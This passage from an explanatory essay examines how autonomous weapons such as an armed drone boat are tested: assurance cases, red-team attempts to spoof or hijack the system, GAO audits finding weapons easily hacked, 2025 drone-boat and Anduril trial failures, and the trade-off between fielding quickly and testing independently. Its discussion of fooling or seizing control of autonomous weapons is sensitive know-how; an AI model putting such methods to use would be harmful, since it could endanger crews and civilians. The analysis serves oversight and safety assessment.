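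An enemy can look for the combination that the testers missed. The guidebook therefore treats exploitable vulnerabilities as a separate challenge and adversarial testing as a separate method. For the boat, a red team might disguise a minelayer as a fishing vessel, send false position signals or try to take over the radio link. It might also try to make the boat attack a real fishing vessel, which could help an enemy more than saving one minelayer. Testers should report these results next to the error rate but not average them into it, because an enemy can reuse a disguise that works.

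The engineers can bring all this together in an assurance case:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement describes what the commander needs | Review by sailors who know the strait | It covers fishing vessels but not ferries or rafts |
| The boat meets the requirement in ordinary traffic | 3,000 representative encounters | The simulator draws every fishing vessel with a clear deck |
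| No common combination of conditions defeats it | 1,331 designed encounters | The factors leave out spray on the camera lens |
| An enemy cannot easily make it attack the wrong vessel | Red-team trial | The red team could not use a real fishing boat |
| An operator can stop it in time | Trials with ordinary crews | The radio link fails during jamming |

The guidebook places assurance cases in its chapter on acquisition and development strategy, well before the chapters on running tests. If the engineers write down these claims before they build the boat, they can see that they will need a fishing vessel for the red team and recordings of real traffic. If they start after the tests, they can only arrange the results they already have. A defeater can also send them back to an earlier step. For example, if the red team finds that stacked floats confuse the network, the engineers have to add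 deck cargo to the factors and run the designed encounters again.

The directive and the manual require much of the evidence in the table, but neither requires anyone to assemble it into an assurance case. A programme can therefore comply with both and still give the approving officials test reports with no argument connecting them.

### What auditors found

The public knows little about how the senior reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the process the department set up in 2012. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons they had reviewed. There are good reasons to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but secrecy about whether a review took place is harder to justify,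 and it prevents outsiders from judging whether the process has ever stopped an unsafe weapon.

The department's independent test office, led by the director of operational test and evaluation, approves test plans and judges results only for programmes on its oversight list. The directive's testing requirements also apply to programmes that aren't on the list, but the military services that want those weapons largely check their own work. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025.

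The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines "responsible AI", the department's programme for making its AI safe and trustworthy. The department set out 64 lines of work for the programme in 2022. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing, including unfilled posts. It recommended that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer define the roles and meeting frequency for the forum where officials are supposed to settle disputes over responsible AI. GAO surveyed only ten projects, while the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so GAO's findings about the department as an organisation are stronger than any conclusion about a typical project.

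According to GAO, that officer reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the department's research priorities. Under the directive, the officer monitors the AI and cybersecurity of autonomous weapons and advises the defense secretary on them. The officer may find it harder to advise that a promising weapon isn't ready when that advice has to pass through the official responsible for developing new technology.

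The most worrying audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), found that between 2012 and 2017 Defense Department testers discovered serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Some programme officials thought their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic.

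Those results predate the current directive and manual, and security may have improved since, but they are still a reasonable starting point for judging a new weapon. If 90 per cent of weapons have a serious vulnerability when testing begins, and a red team finds an existing one seven times out of ten, a weapon in which the team finds nothing still has a 73 per cent chance of having one. The observer in the Little Bird section started from even odds, so the equivalent figure there would be about 23 per cent. A programme with no special protection against attack therefore needs much more than one clean test to show that its weapon is secure.

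### Drone boats and Anduril's trials

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 showed what can happen before a system is ready. Reuters reported in August that a drone boat had stalled during a navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats were made by two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks before the collision, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain was thrown into the water and rescued.

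A Reuters source said both incidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. As with Waymo's school-bus fault, separate tests of each part could easily miss such a communication problem. The boat may execute every valid command and the software may send commands in the correct format, yet the two may interpret a command differently or hold conflicting information about whether the boat is under tow. Analysts applying STPA to the command to accelerate would have to consider what happens if the boat receives it while attached to another vessel.

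The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it did not apply to these boats if they were unarmed. A fast, heavy boat can kill someone even without a weapon, but the danger to the captain would then have fallen under general safety rules. A programme that later armed the same boat would need to examine its navigation as carefully as its targeting.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described several setbacks at Anduril, the company that makes the YFQ-44A. During a navy exercise off California in May, more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's Lattice software rejected commands and went idle. The idle state was meant to be safe, but it left the boats as obstacles for other vessels. Navy personnel warned in a report of safety violations and possible loss of life. That summer a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Anduril's uncrewed jet in a ground test, and in August a test of its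 Anvil counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

Anduril replied that such problems are a normal part of developing weapons, that trials exist to expose faults, and that its engineers were making progress. This is a strong reply for the engine fault, which appeared on the ground before the first flight, with nobody on board, when a developer should want to find it. The reply is less convincing for the fire, because a well-planned trial also limits the harm if the system fails.

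The exercise in May is harder to assess. If the boats all stopped for the same reason, the exercise revealed a single fault, which the company may have been able to fix with one update. But going idle, like Cruise's manoeuvre to the side of the road, is safe only if the vehicle stops in a safe place. Stalling among other boats can lead to a collision, as it did in the later test. The warning from navy personnel also suggests that they thought the trial exposed people to unreasonable risk.

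The Journal also reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after the drones crashed and missed their targets. The company's argument about trials does not apply in the same way here, because the soldiers were relying on the drones in combat. Anduril did learn something about enemy jamming from their experience that it might not have learned on a test range. The dispute over how the Pentagon should buy autonomous weapons is largely about who should bear the losses that come with such lessons.

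### The case for fielding quickly

Delay can kill people too. If drones attack troops every week, a weapon that stops half the drones now does more good than one that stops 60 per cent in two years. By then, the enemy may also have changed its drones, so the long test would have measured performance against outdated ones. Users in the field meet weather, terrain and enemy tricks that test planners didn't foresee. If engineers can update the weapon within days, a month of use can improve it more than a month on a test range.

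This thinking now shapes American policy on counter-drone weapons. A September 2026 memo from Hegseth required officials to treat delays in handling requests for them as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo named safety reviews and radio-frequency permits among the causes of delay. Under a corrected version in November, officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force leading counter-drone work, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

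The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to have working by October 2027. Its mission includes building uncrewed systems quickly and adapting them in use, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Some of these measures save time without removing a test. The September memo has the counter-drone task force keep a central store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that each base does not have to repeat the same analysis. It also orders a single process for approving the cybersecurity of systems that testers have already validated, which should take days or weeks instead of months. The risk is that a base will reuse an assessment that does not apply to its conditions. For example, an interceptor that is safe over an empty desert range may not be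 safe next to a civilian airport.

### The case for testing independently first

People in the field can only learn from failures they notice. A crew will notice if a drone crashes, but not if an enemy has found a hidden flaw and is saving it for a major battle. They will also learn little about rare mistakes, because an autonomous weapon may fire only a few times a year. A red team with the source code can look for hidden flaws beforehand and report them.

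Independent testing matters because a programme's own staff want their weapon to succeed and tend to test for what they expect to happen. Hawley saw testers rewrite scenarios to work around the weaknesses of Patriot crews. In the 2018 audit, officials dismissed successful attacks on their own systems. Outside testers can also be wrong, but they do not lose their budget or promotion if the weapon fails.

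Senator Gallego's letter, as summarised by his office, asks how the updated directive will prevent friendly fire, and whether the department has considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an American autonomous weapon. If the accident killed people in an allied country, that country might close its bases and airspace to American forces. The harm would extend far beyond the weapon and its unit, so the unit's commander is not well placed to accept the risk alone.

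### Weighing a delay against a fault

A rough calculation can show where the two sides disagree. Suppose drone attacks on a base kill two people a month, and a new weapon would prevent half of those deaths. If an independent trial delayed fielding by four months, four people would die whom the weapon would have saved. Suppose also that the weapon may have a fault that would kill 20 people on its own side before anyone fixed it, and that the trial has a 70 per cent chance of finding the fault.

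If the chance of such a fault is 10 per cent, the trial saves an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × 20, or 1.4 lives, and the commander should field the weapon at once. If the chance is 50 per cent, the trial saves an average of seven lives, and testing first is better. The two choices are equally good at about 29 per cent. The trial is worth more if its results also protect other bases that will receive the same weapon, while a longer trial or heavier attacks strengthen the case for fielding the weapon at once.

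The chance of a fault is the hardest number to obtain, and the developer's own estimate of it is the least independent. The 2018 audit suggests that the chance of a security flaw starts out high. A log that records only the "risk of inaction" would omit the risk of early use. Officials could record both, along with the name of the person who accepted the risk of early use and the evidence that person had.

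The commander could also use the new weapon immediately in a mode that requires an operator's consent for every shot, while independent testers examine the automatic mode on a range. The weapon would respond somewhat more slowly to a large attack, and the Tornado shooting shows that consent alone is a weak safeguard. But the fault in the calculation could then do less harm, and the users' records would help the testers choose realistic scenarios. Similarly, the navy could first send the armed boat into the strait without ammunition and have it report which vessels it would have attacked. Engineers would learn as much from each wrong choice as from a mistaken attack, without harming the fishermen.
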